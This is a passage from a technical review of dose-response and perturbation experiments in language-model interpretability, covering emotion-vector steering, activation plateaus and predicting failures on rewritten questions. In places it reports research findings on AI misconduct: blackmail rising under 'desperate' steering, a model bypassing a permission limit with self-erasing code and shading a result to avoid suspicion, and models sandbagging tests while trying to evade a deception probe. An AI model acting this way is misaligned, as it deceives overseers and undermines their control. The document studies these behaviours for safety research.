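|---|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
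| "Calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |

For "desperate", the rate rises by 22 percentage points over the first step and by 50 over the second, so the gain in probability isn't constant. In log-odds, the second step is about 2.2. If the first step were the same size, the starting rate would be about 3%. At that rate, a sample of 50 runs would contain no blackmail about a fifth of the time, so these three points can't distinguish a constant gain in log-odds from a changing one.

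As the strength of the "angry" vector increased, blackmail peaked at about 0.025 and then declined. At the highest strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage and didn't count as blackmail. The behavioural reading fell because the model had switched to a different kind of misconduct.

None of these experiments supplies the evidence missing from the painkiller test. To get it, someone would have to hold the amount of Tylenol fixed, steer with "afraid", and measure how the advice changes.

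When steering Llama, Hong found a stronger correlation across 35 vectors than the original study did, but with the opposite sign (r = −0.962). Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved the average preference in the expected direction. "Content" lowered the steered activities by 4.6 Elo points, and "hostile" raised them by 0.7. In the post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong attributes the reversal to safety training. On this account, positive steering makes helpful activities more attractive but makes unsafe ones so much less attractive that the average falls.

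That may be right, since an earlier run with fewer unpleasant activities gave a small positive effect for "grateful". But Hong also steered at a single layer, while the original study used several. And the effects are roughly fifty times smaller than Claude's, a gap too large for the narrower spread of Llama's scores to explain. Hong therefore reproduced the ordered readings reasonably well, but not the effect on preferences.

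### Emotion or situation

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the vectors may represent features of the situation rather than emotions. These features include how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction built from emotional stories will overlap with the model's representations of these features. On the painkiller prompts, the "afraid" reading would then rise because the model represents a person in medical danger.

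Steering with the "desperate" vector doesn't establish that desperation causes the blackmail. If the vector overlaps with a direction for running out of options, adding it adds some of both, and either could be the cause. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the "terrified" reading on the cheerful user's message as an assessment of the situation, since the user expresses no fear. The disagreement is over whether that assessment affects the model's behaviour through anything resembling an emotion.

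Peiris draws most of the evidence from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing. In one set of experiments, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common. Steering towards either paranoia or perfectionism made the model more careful, although paranoia is an unpleasant emotional state and perfectionism is a personality trait. A shared representation of a risky situation would explain this. Peiris also notes that the "satisfied" reading once rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. This example is less persuasive, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

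To separate the two hypotheses, Peiris proposes a test on two episodes from the same system card in which the model hid what it had done. In one, it got around a permission limit with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic analysed both episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the system card gives no emotion readings for these episodes. Peiris's test is to take those readings:

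- If they stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the structure that matters for concealment lies outside anything the emotion vectors can measure.
- If they show a recognisable pattern that follows the features, the emotion account holds up.

A companion test checks whether features associated with cheating become active before the "desperate" reading rises, or only afterwards, when the model fails at a task and then cheats. If the cheating features become active first or at the same time, Peiris would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation.

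The test would be easy for Anthropic to run, and a flat result would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to detect dangerous behaviour with emotion readings. The test would do less to decide between the two hypotheses. Someone who believes in functional emotions could accept a flat result by arguing that concealment isn't an emotional behaviour. A matching result wouldn't rule out the situational account, because that account also predicts some correlation between situations and emotion vectors. Peiris accepts that finding the right representation would take further interventions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply.

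### Polite, random and toxic words

In the emotion experiments, the researchers chose which directions to read before they varied the dose. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead used the perturbations to choose which parts of the model to read. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions on science, arithmetic and academic subjects. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana"), or toxic at one of three levels, which they set with an automatic toxicity score between 0 and 1.

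In three small open models, they traced which internal features contributed to each answer. They called these features nodes and sorted them by how much their activation varied across the added words. The steadiest quarter became "core" nodes and the most changeable quarter became "variant" nodes. On the science questions, the average activations were:

| Added word | Core nodes | Change | Variant nodes | Change |
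|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | – | 0.051 | – |
| Polite | 0.168 | −40% | 0.106 | +108% |
| Random | 0.190 | −32% | 0.130 | +155% |
| Low toxicity | 0.191 | −32% | 0.109 | +114% |
| Medium toxicity | 0.162 | −42% | 0.125 | +145% |
| High toxicity | 0.172 | −39% | 0.134 | +163% |

Readings from the variant nodes follow the order of the prompts' toxicity, while readings from the core nodes fall. An average over the whole network could have hidden this difference. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that toxic words divert computation from stable reasoning.

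The table offers only limited support for a proportional response. Adding even a mildly toxic word more than doubles the activation of the variant nodes, while going from mild to severe toxicity adds only another 23%. Words like "banana" have nearly as large an effect as the worst profanity. The decline in the core nodes doesn't track the level of toxicity, and it is statistically significant only for medium and high toxicity.

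The selection of nodes also guarantees part of the result, because nodes were assigned to the variant group for changing in response to these same words. The most active features often corresponded to the added word itself, such as "banana" or a particular insult. A rise in such a feature shows that the model processed the word, but it doesn't show that the word disturbed the model's reasoning.

No single model has yet shown both a graded internal response and a graded loss of accuracy. The two were measured on partly different sets of models. Accuracy fell steadily from low to high toxicity in four of the seven models tested, but none of those four was among the three with internal readings. Of the two models with both kinds of measurement, Gemma-2-2B lost about a third of its accuracy at every level of toxicity, but the losses didn't follow the order of the levels, and LLaMA-3.2-1B didn't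 get worse at all. Random words lowered average accuracy in all seven models, though not significantly in LLaMA-3.2-1B. When the models could answer freely instead of in one token, the effects were smaller and mostly no longer significant.

### An instruction as the dose

A dose can also be an instruction with only two levels. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. A later replication ran the test on 14 open-weight models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. For each word, the researchers built a concept vector from the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and measured its cosine similarity with the activations while the model processed the sentence. They supplied the sentence themselves, so the text was identical in both conditions.

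In every model, the concept was present above baseline when the prompt told the model to think about it. When the prompt told the model not to, the concept stayed near the baseline, though often slightly above zero. The baseline came from vectors for unrelated words. Both prompts name the word, so mentioning it can't explain the gap between them, and the gap was much smaller between control prompts that affirmed or denied something about the word. The gap generally began in the later half of the layers and showed no clear trend with model size. Since even the smallest models have it, the researchers suspect that the instruction only marks the word as worth attending to, without any self-monitoring. They haven't traced the mechanism.

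Comparing a prompt that tells the model to think about a word with one that tells it not to can show which way the internal reading moves, but not the gain, which is how much the reading moves per unit of change in the prompt. "Don't think about it" could be a dose of zero, a negative dose or a small positive one. Promising a reward for thinking about the word in one condition and a punishment in the other produced a somewhat smaller gap than the direct instructions did, but there is no measure of how far apart any of these prompts are.

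The prompt reliably shifted the internal reading but barely changed the behavioural one. The Qwen and Gemma models had a high probability of copying the sentence correctly under both instructions, apart from its final token. The researchers also tested whether a model could use the same ability to evade a probe. They had Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B deliberately fail certain test questions, and in some runs told them to suppress any internal sign of deception. Both models kept deliberately failing the questions, and the probe detected the deception about as well as it did without that instruction.

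## Flat regions and thresholds inside the model

Moving a single activation along a measured path shows flat stretches and jumps more clearly than a graded prompt does, because a graded prompt changes many things at once. A trained network may barely respond to a small change in the activation, then respond abruptly to a slightly larger one.

### From one activation to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, started with pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word. They recorded the activation at that word after the first layer, which gives an activation A for one prompt and B for the other. Then they ran the first prompt again with this activation in place of A:

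A + α(B − A)

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the model receives B. For 50 values of α in between, they measured how far the output had moved:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F stands for all the layers after the first, and the double bars for the length of a vector.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve was nearly straight for similar prompts, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" followed by either "mist" or "dust". But for "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The model's top next-word predictions for these two prompts are "quiet" and "a", and the gap between the logits of those words jumped in much the same way. Both quantities are measured before the softmax, so the softmax can't have caused these jumps, although it can cause the S-shaped curves in probability.

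Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, within which the output changes little, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. They divided each curve by its final value, d(1), so every curve ends at 1, however small the total change was. A straight curve could therefore reflect a small, steady change within a single region, as they interpret it, or a large, steady change.

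They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books and measured the steepest slope of each curve. The median of these slopes was higher in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and it rose during training. Networks with random initial parameters responded almost linearly, so the models learn the thresholds. Measuring the slope for each pair separately was a good choice, because a median curve can sharpen when the jumps move to similar positions along the path, even if no single curve gets steeper. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

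In an earlier experiment on GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*) rotated one real activation in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40°. Artificial activations drawn at random had no such flat region around them, and neither did those that Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*) built more carefully from the features of a sparse autoencoder. A researcher who starts from an artificial activation may therefore miss the flat region.

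### How a small bend becomes a threshold

A sharp threshold can build up over several layers without any single layer containing one. In an invented example, suppose x is an activation's position on the path from A (x = 0) to B (x = 1), and every layer moves it to 3x² − 2x³. Each layer then pulls the activation slightly towards the nearer end.

| Position at the start | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
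|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 layer | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1 |
| After 2 layers | 0 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1 |
| After 4 layers | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |

Between 0.4 and 0.6, the gain is about 1.5 after one layer and about 4 after four.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found this kind of build-up in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus were flatter and the jumps sharper when there were more layers between the perturbation and the reading. The plateaus disappeared when they froze every MLP block's output at its average over the path, but freezing the attention blocks made little difference. A version of the model without LayerNorm, the step that rescales activations, gave almost the same curves. This suggests that rescaling isn't essential either, although that version started out with LayerNorm and may have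 learned a substitute.

Layers also cancel some of what earlier layers write. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other in five of seven open model families. They suggest that this helps explain why steering fails at low strengths. The counteraction was strongest on punctuation and numbers, which complicates tests that use a number in the prompt as the dose.

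### Single directions and mixtures

How far a plateau extends depends on the direction of the push, which we have a theoretical reason to expect. Models are thought to represent more features than an activation has numbers (superposition). The features' directions therefore can't all be perpendicular, and each active feature interferes slightly with the others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress this interference while keeping the signals, so it should respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to a push of the same size spread over several.

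Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They perturbed the activation at the last token in layer 2 and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. To keep the length of the activation a fixed, they rotated it:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u

Here α is an angle, and u is the part of the chosen direction that is perpendicular to a, scaled to length 1. For example, the toy activation (3, 4) has length 5, and (−0.8, 0.6) is a perpendicular direction. Rotating the activation 30° toward that direction gives about (0.6, 4.96), which also has length 5. Adding 2.5 units of the direction instead would give (1, 5.5), which has length of about 5.6, so any response might come from the extra length.

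The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median response over 30 short prompts passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the researchers set the threshold at half the lower of the two maximum responses. A single threshold for all pairs had failed because some directions were far more sensitive than others, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure. Even a straight line passes half its maximum somewhere, so a plateau has to be identified from the shape of the whole curve rather than from this angle.

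Next, they turned the activation towards mixtures of two directions, such as wealth and gender. At the point where a mixture breaks the plateau, let x be the size of its component along the first direction, divided by the size that breaks the plateau when the first direction acts alone. Let y be the same for the second direction. The researchers fitted

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

This curve is called a superellipse. If p = 2, it is a circle, and mixtures break the plateau at the same overall size as pure directions. As p grows, the curve bulges towards a square, where the plateau breaks only once one component is large enough to break it alone. For an even mixture (x = y), the overall push has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure one, which is 12% larger at p = 3 and 41% larger as the curve approaches a square. For wealth and gender, the fit gave p = 2.40.

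The study compared six types of direction:

- Contrastive directions are average differences between prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".
- Sparse-autoencoder latents are the directions from which a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations. The study used the 33 most active.
- MELBO directions come from a search for pushes of fixed length that change a later layer as much as possible.
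- Principal components come from the model's activations on 10,000 short pieces of web text.
- Random-difference directions are average differences between prompts paired at random.
- Random directions have no connection to the model's activations.

| Direction type | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture at the mean p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
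| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

The effect is small but consistent, at least for contrastive directions. Their average p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and across changes to the layers, the threshold, the source of text or the measure of response. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The MELBO result is much less certain because its interval overlaps those of all three controls.

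The random-difference control matters most because it shares the statistical structure of real activations and lacks only a common concept. In a 2024 post, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that pushes towards other real activations left the plateau sooner than random pushes. Heimersheim later added a note that differences in the baseline might largely explain that result.

### What the exponent can establish

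Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the size of the response to a push v as

R(v) = F(w₁|f₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·v|ᵖ + …)

Each f is a feature direction, each w is the model's sensitivity to that direction, and F is a function that turns the sum into a response. p describes how directions combine. It doesn't measure how abrupt the response is, because F can have almost any rising shape. Whether p is 2 or higher, the response could be gradual or sudden.

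At p = 2, the sum is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the activation has dimensions, so it can't favour a larger set of features over all their mixtures. If every direction is equally sensitive, features don't differ from other directions. If some are more sensitive than others, certain mixtures of the strong ones will be more sensitive than the weakest feature. An exponent above 2 removes this limit, which is why the researchers consider it necessary for error correction that favours features.

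They don't consider a high exponent p sufficient to identify a feature. If it were, one could find features without labelled examples by searching for directions with a high p. They tried this in preliminary experiments and found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features.

A low exponent is not decisive either, because the candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. The researchers ran the same test on a small artificial network whose features they knew. The true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models. The real features of language models may therefore have higher exponents than the study measured. But the artificial network has two layers and an unusual activation function, and the researchers put little weight on its exact values.

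The plateaus may also have explanations other than error correction. Training may make models robust around familiar activations, or the layers may push unfamiliar activations back towards familiar ones without treating any fixed set of directions as special. A commenter on the 2024 GPT-2 post argued that a model that works correctly and represents concepts as directions would produce similar results without superposition. The exponents are harder to explain that way than the plateaus are, since they show a preference for particular directions, but they don't show that the model uses those directions to correct errors.

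### A proportional response to very small doses

*Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024) reports a result that seems to conflict with plateaus. Luick gave three models a sequence of 64 random tokens twice in a row. Induction is a model's ability to predict token B after token A because B followed A earlier in the text. Luick multiplied one token's vector by (1 − ε) at the model's input and measured how far the activations at later positions moved. The response was strong 63 positions later, at the token just before the perturbed token's repeat.

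For ε below about 0.1, the distance moved at every position was proportional to ε, so the pattern across positions kept its shape. Luick calls this regime scale-invariant. It held across a hundredfold range of ε in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL, and Luick found it in every layer of Gemma-2-2B.

Much of the conflict disappears once the doses are comparable. Because of the rescaling before each block, shortening a token's vector hardly affects what the first block computes. The disturbance comes mainly from adding that block's unchanged output to a shorter vector, which turns the sum slightly. If the output is perpendicular to the vector, shortening the vector by 10% turns the sum by at most about 3°. The plateau in GPT-2 extended to about 40°. Luick's doses may therefore lie entirely inside the flat region, where a response can be proportional and still tiny:

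| Rotation | 0° | 1° | 2° | 4° | 40° | 50° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (invented) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6 | 90 |

On a plot that includes 50°, the first four readings look like zero. Enlarged, they form a straight line.

The choice of response measure explains some of the rest. Luick also measured one minus the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed activations, and this grew with the square of ε. That is consistent with proportional growth in distance, because an activation that moves sideways by twice as much turns through about twice the angle, and for small angles one minus the cosine is roughly proportional to the square of the angle (0.0006 at 2° and 0.0024 at 4°). A response that is proportional in distance therefore starts out flat in cosine terms. KL divergence, the measure of changed predictions behind the 40° figure for GPT-2, also starts with zero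 slope. The choice of measure can't fully explain plateaus, though, because Janiak and colleagues found them in distance, and the random activations in GPT-2 had none under the same measure.

The experiments also differ in ways that no calculation can correct for. Luick averaged over random tokens and measured the effect at other positions, which it can reach only through attention. The plateau studies used ordinary text and mostly measured the effect at the perturbed position. A direct test would rotate the same activations by angles from 0.01° to 90° and plot distance against angle on log-log axes. A proportional response inside a plateau would appear as a line of slope 1 that steepens near the boundary.

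### The return of displaced activations

If layers absorb small disturbances, a displaced activation should move back towards its usual path as it passes through them. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, though with large displacements. They laid a grid of points over the plane of the two directions along which activations vary most, then replaced the model's activation with each point in turn, which they call teleporting. After teleporting in layers 7, 15 and 23, the activations moved back fairly reliably towards the original path. Recovery was poor from layer 0 and worst from layer 31, the last layer, where almost no computation remains.

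Each replacement kept only two coordinates of an activation with 4,096 numbers, so it destroyed nearly everything specific to the prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts accept that the method may not show how a model responds to subtler changes.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, made a gentler change to the same model by adding a concept vector to the residual stream. In later layers, the projection of the disturbance onto the added vector shrank roughly exponentially. Because the residual stream is a running sum, this can happen only if later layers add something in the opposite direction. The cosine similarity between the perturbed and normal activations also climbed back towards 1, but on its own this is weak evidence of correction. Activations grow in magnitude as layers add to them, so a fixed disturbance becomes a smaller share of the total even if nothing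 opposes it.

A disturbance can affect other positions before it fades from where it began, and a measurement taken only at the original position would miss that effect. After an injection into one of five sentences at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention to that sentence more than to the other four.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the regions to which activations may be returning. They drew circles of equal-length activations through pairs of real ones and passed every point through several layers. Neighbouring points stayed relatively close together near each real activation, but the layers pushed them apart between the two, forming a barrier. Pairs of artificial activations with similar overall statistics generally shared one region with no barrier. A real pair had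 a higher barrier than an artificial pair 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model. Artificial activations also began to grow in length at the normal rate after enough layers, an indirect sign that they had drifted into more natural regions.

### Choosing doses when there may be a threshold

Suppose that an experiment with six doses gives these results:

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
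| Reading | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Gain over the step | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Someone who tested only dose 1 would see 1% of the full effect and might well conclude that the perturbation doesn't affect the model. But that null result is weak evidence about the effect of dose 3. It also applies only to the layers tested, because plateaus are flatter when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement.

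A straight line fitted to all six points has a correlation of 0.89, but its slope of 2.5 is 25 times the gain on the flat stretches and about a quarter of the gain at the jump. The slope also depends on which doses the researcher chose, because more doses on the upper plateau would flatten the line without any change in the model. It is more informative to report the dose at which the response rises, with extra measurements around that point.

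That dose can differ from one input to the next, which is a problem for steering at a fixed strength. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese and compared three ways of setting the strength. The first used a single strength tuned on 1,000 activations. The second used a separate strength for each activation, chosen to move the activation to the flattest part of the neighbouring region. The third used the strength that worked best for each activation in hindsight. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's top choice of next token was Chinese.

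| Strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| One tuned strength | 68% | 75% |
| Aimed at the neighbouring region | 69% | 78% |
| Best in hindsight | 79% | 82% |

Aiming at the region helped only slightly on the kind of text used for tuning and somewhat more on other text. The hindsight figures are an upper limit, because the strength was chosen after seeing the outcome, but they suggest that a single strength is too weak or too strong for a fair number of inputs.

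## Why the size of an internal change does not fix its effect

Most of the curves that show plateaus plot how far an activation moved but not in which direction. Two changes of equal size can shift the model's answer in opposite directions.

Suppose two rewordings of a prompt each shift a toy activation by (1, 0) at some layer. A few layers later, one shift has become (1, 1) and the other (1, −1). Both have length √2. If the model's answer depends only on the second number, the (1, 1) shift moves the answer by +1 and the (1, −1) shift moves it by −1. If the answer depends only on the first number, the two shifts have the same effect.

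### Along and across the incoming change

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, give the general version. They compare a model's activations for an original question and a rewritten one, at the last token of the prompt. Let δa be the difference between the two at an earlier layer and δb the difference at a later layer. Then

δb = (1 + q)δa + r

The number q describes how far the layers in between lengthened or shortened the incoming shift. The vector r is everything they added at right angles to it. If ρ is the length of r divided by the length of δa, Pythagoras' theorem gives the gain, which here is the length of δb divided by the length of δa:

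gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

Both toy shifts have q = 0, ρ = 1 and a gain of √2. The direction of r doesn't appear in the formula, but it does affect the answer. If the answer depends on the activation through a list of weights g, it changes by

g·δb = (1 + q)(g·δa) + g·r

Reversing r leaves q, ρ and the gain unchanged but flips the sign of the last term. If that term is the larger of the two in magnitude, the whole effect changes sign. An activation in Gemma 4 31B has 5,376 numbers, so r can also point in any other direction in a space of 5,375 dimensions.

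This follows from algebra and holds for any two vectors. Experiments are needed to show whether the direction of r matters in a real model.

### Predicting which rewrites cause errors

Hu and colleagues used 500 multiple-choice questions and six rewrites of each, including one that adds a red herring and one that recasts a sentence in the form "It was X that …". For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly before rewriting. Qwen3-32B then answered 193 of 2,394 rewrites incorrectly, and Gemma 4 31B answered 185 of 2,568 incorrectly.

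They tried to predict these failures from three numbers. The first is the answer margin on the original question, the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the strongest wrong one. A rewrite has to reduce this margin to zero before the answer changes. The other two are the displacement (the length of δa) and the gain. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success (0.5 for guessing).

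| Model | Margin alone | Margin, displacement and gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.787 | 0.910 |

The test questions and the type of rewrite were new to the predictor, but the researchers had picked the layers (52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen, 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma) using the same data. On rewrites of a second set of questions, Qwen's margin alone predicted failure better than the three numbers together (0.956 against 0.926), although only 15 rewrites failed. The predictor also overestimated the average risk of failure on these rewrites, at 10% when 2.5% failed.

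The size of an internal change still helps predict failure. In pairs of rewrites of the same Qwen question, where the margin can't help predict which one fails, the failing rewrite had the higher gain 78% of the time. Hu and colleagues also used the score to search for risky rewrites of 241 new questions without looking at the model's answers. About 20% of the rewrites they found failed, compared with 2.5% of a low-risk group.

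An earlier predictor that used the direction of the shift failed at layer 32 of Qwen. The researchers calculated the gradient of each margin, which gives the change in the margin per tiny push in any direction, and multiplied it by the actual shift to predict the new margin. This method had an AUROC of 0.683, worse than the original margin alone, and almost never predicted that an answer would flip. A gradient describes only the effect of very small pushes, so it can't show a threshold that only a larger push would reach. The approach worked far better at layer 54. Adding a gradient estimate to the three numbers ranked all 14 failures in a later test above every success of the same rewrite type. But that calculation needs the correct answer and the original question, so it couldn't serve as a warning system.

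In a steering experiment reported in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), the immediate change in an internal coordinate was similarly only weakly correlated with the change in how much the model repeated itself. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and sampling temperature, the correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.84 for the later change in the same coordinate.

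### Holding the gain fixed and changing the direction

Along one fixed direction, the effect of a change can depend on its size in a very orderly way. Hu and colleagues took 187 rewritten questions that Qwen answered incorrectly and moved the layer-54 activation partway back to its value for the original question.

| Share of the shift removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
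| Change in margin | 0 | 1.11 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 4.79 |
| Change over the step | – | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Failures corrected | 0% | 18% | 51% | 69% | 81% |

The margin changes almost proportionally, in steps that grow by less than a fifth. The share of corrected answers rises much less evenly, because each answer flips when its own margin passes zero.

Internal changes of the same size can have very different effects depending on their direction. For 72 of the failures, removing half the shift raised the margin by 2.15 and corrected 51% of them. Changes of equal size in random directions raised the margin by 0.01 and corrected 3%.

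That comparison has a weakness, because a push towards the original activation also reduces the distance from it faster than any other push of the same length. A swap experiment removes this advantage. For each of 44 questions, the researchers took one rewrite that failed and one that succeeded, and swapped the directions of r between them while keeping q, ρ and the gain fixed. As a control, they turned r by the same angle in random directions.

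| Swap | Result of the swap | Result of random turns |
|---|---|---|
| Failing rewrite gets the successful direction | 75% corrected | 39% corrected |
| Successful rewrite gets the failing direction | 34% become wrong | 1% become wrong |

The 39% suggests that a good part of the repair comes from turning r away from a harmful direction, whatever its new direction. The second row is cleaner evidence, because the failing direction often broke a correct answer and random turns almost never did. The researchers inserted the swapped activation directly, so the experiment shows what the later layers do with it, but not that the earlier layers would ever produce it.

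In another Gemma experiment, a smaller displacement did not mean more corrected trials. The researchers pushed activations at layer 38 in directions taken from other questions, then repeated each push with its sideways part reversed. Both versions had the same length and ended equally far from the original activation. When the directions came from other types of rewrite, the reversed pushes left a smaller displacement at layer 45 in 38 of 48 cases, but they corrected 3 of 96 failing trials, compared with 5 for the unreversed pushes.

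### Repairs with a paired direction

If direction matters this much, a single direction might repair most failures. Hu and colleagues looked at the output of the attention block in layer 54 of Qwen. For each rewrite, they subtracted this output from the output for the original question and added the difference, which they call the paired direction, back in.

The first test covered all rewrites, including successful ones, and found no clear benefit, even though the displacement shrank by about 10%. The correction pulls the answer back towards what it was for the original question, so it helps when a rewrite has lowered the margin and harms when it has raised it. These effects roughly cancel. The researchers then restricted the claim to failures and fixed the procedure before trying it on 250 new questions. It corrected 13 of 27 failures, while random directions corrected none in 108 attempts.

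The paired direction might simply contain the letter of the correct option. To test this, the researchers rotated the options through four orders and borrowed directions from other questions as controls:

| Direction added | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| Paired direction | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| From another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| From another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
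| Random | 0 of 148 |

The letter accounts for only a small part of the effect. But the sample is small, since the 37 failures come from 23 questions and each control had four attempts per failure.

Rotating the answer options also gave evidence against a universal failure direction. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in exactly one, and none failed in all four orders. Every paired direction came from the original question with its options in the same order, so these repairs depend on already having a version of the question that the model answers correctly.

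### A patch is not a rewrite

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of changing Qwen's margin on 601 pairs of original and rewritten questions. Rewriting the question changed the margin by 1.15 on average, ignoring sign. Copying only the last token's layer-54 activation from the rewritten run into the original run changed it by 0.90. Within each pair, the two results differed by 0.39 on average, about a third of the average effect of rewriting.

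Much of this probably happens because the later layers still attend to the other token positions, which in the patched run hold the original question. The same problem appears earlier in the network. When the researchers patched the last token at layer 52 and let the next two layers run normally, the resulting shift at layer 54 differed from the natural shift by 48% of that shift's size.

Even a perfect calculation of the patch's effect would not close the 0.39 gap, because the gap is between two different interventions. A single gradient predicted the patch's effect with an average error of 0.18, and combining gradients from several points between the two activations cut the error to 0.13, but both figures measure only how well a calculation describes the patch. A dose-response curve from patching therefore can't replace the curve that a natural change to the prompt would give.

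### What similarity scores leave out

Many studies summarise an internal change with a score for a whole layer instead of following one activation. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several such scores on the same disturbances. They corrupted 300 passages in six ways (random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens) and tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

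Even the behavioural measures gave conflicting results. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that someone would have to edit to match the clean run. Loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so a higher loss means worse prediction. The smallest GPT-2 had a clean loss of 3.92.

| | Random characters | Random tokens | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, 30% corrupted | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
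| Divergence, 50% corrupted | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Loss, 30% corrupted | 7.21 | 8.57 | 7.38 |
| Loss, 50% corrupted | 6.73 | 10.24 | 8.56 |

Random tokens and random words changed the output by about the same amount, but random tokens raised the loss much more. Increasing random characters from 30% to 50% raised the divergence but lowered the loss, so whether the response rises or falls with a stronger perturbation depends on which measure is used.

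For the model's internals, Chan and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a method that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied to neural networks. It starts by subtracting the average activation from every token's activation. It then takes the dot product of each pair of tokens in the clean run, which gives a table of which tokens resemble each other, and makes the same table for the disturbed run. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, and runs from 0 to 1. If X and Y hold the centred activations, with one row per token, then

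CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Because only the relations between tokens count, CKA stays at 1 if every activation shifts by the same vector, if they all rotate or mirror together, or if they all stretch by the same factor. An invented example with three tokens shows the consequence:

| Token | Clean | Disturbance A | Disturbance B |
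|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |

The runs with disturbances A and B both have a CKA of 0.8 with the clean run. However, A raises the second number at the last token by 0.5, while B lowers it by 0.5, so the two disturbances can affect the answer differently if it depends on that number.

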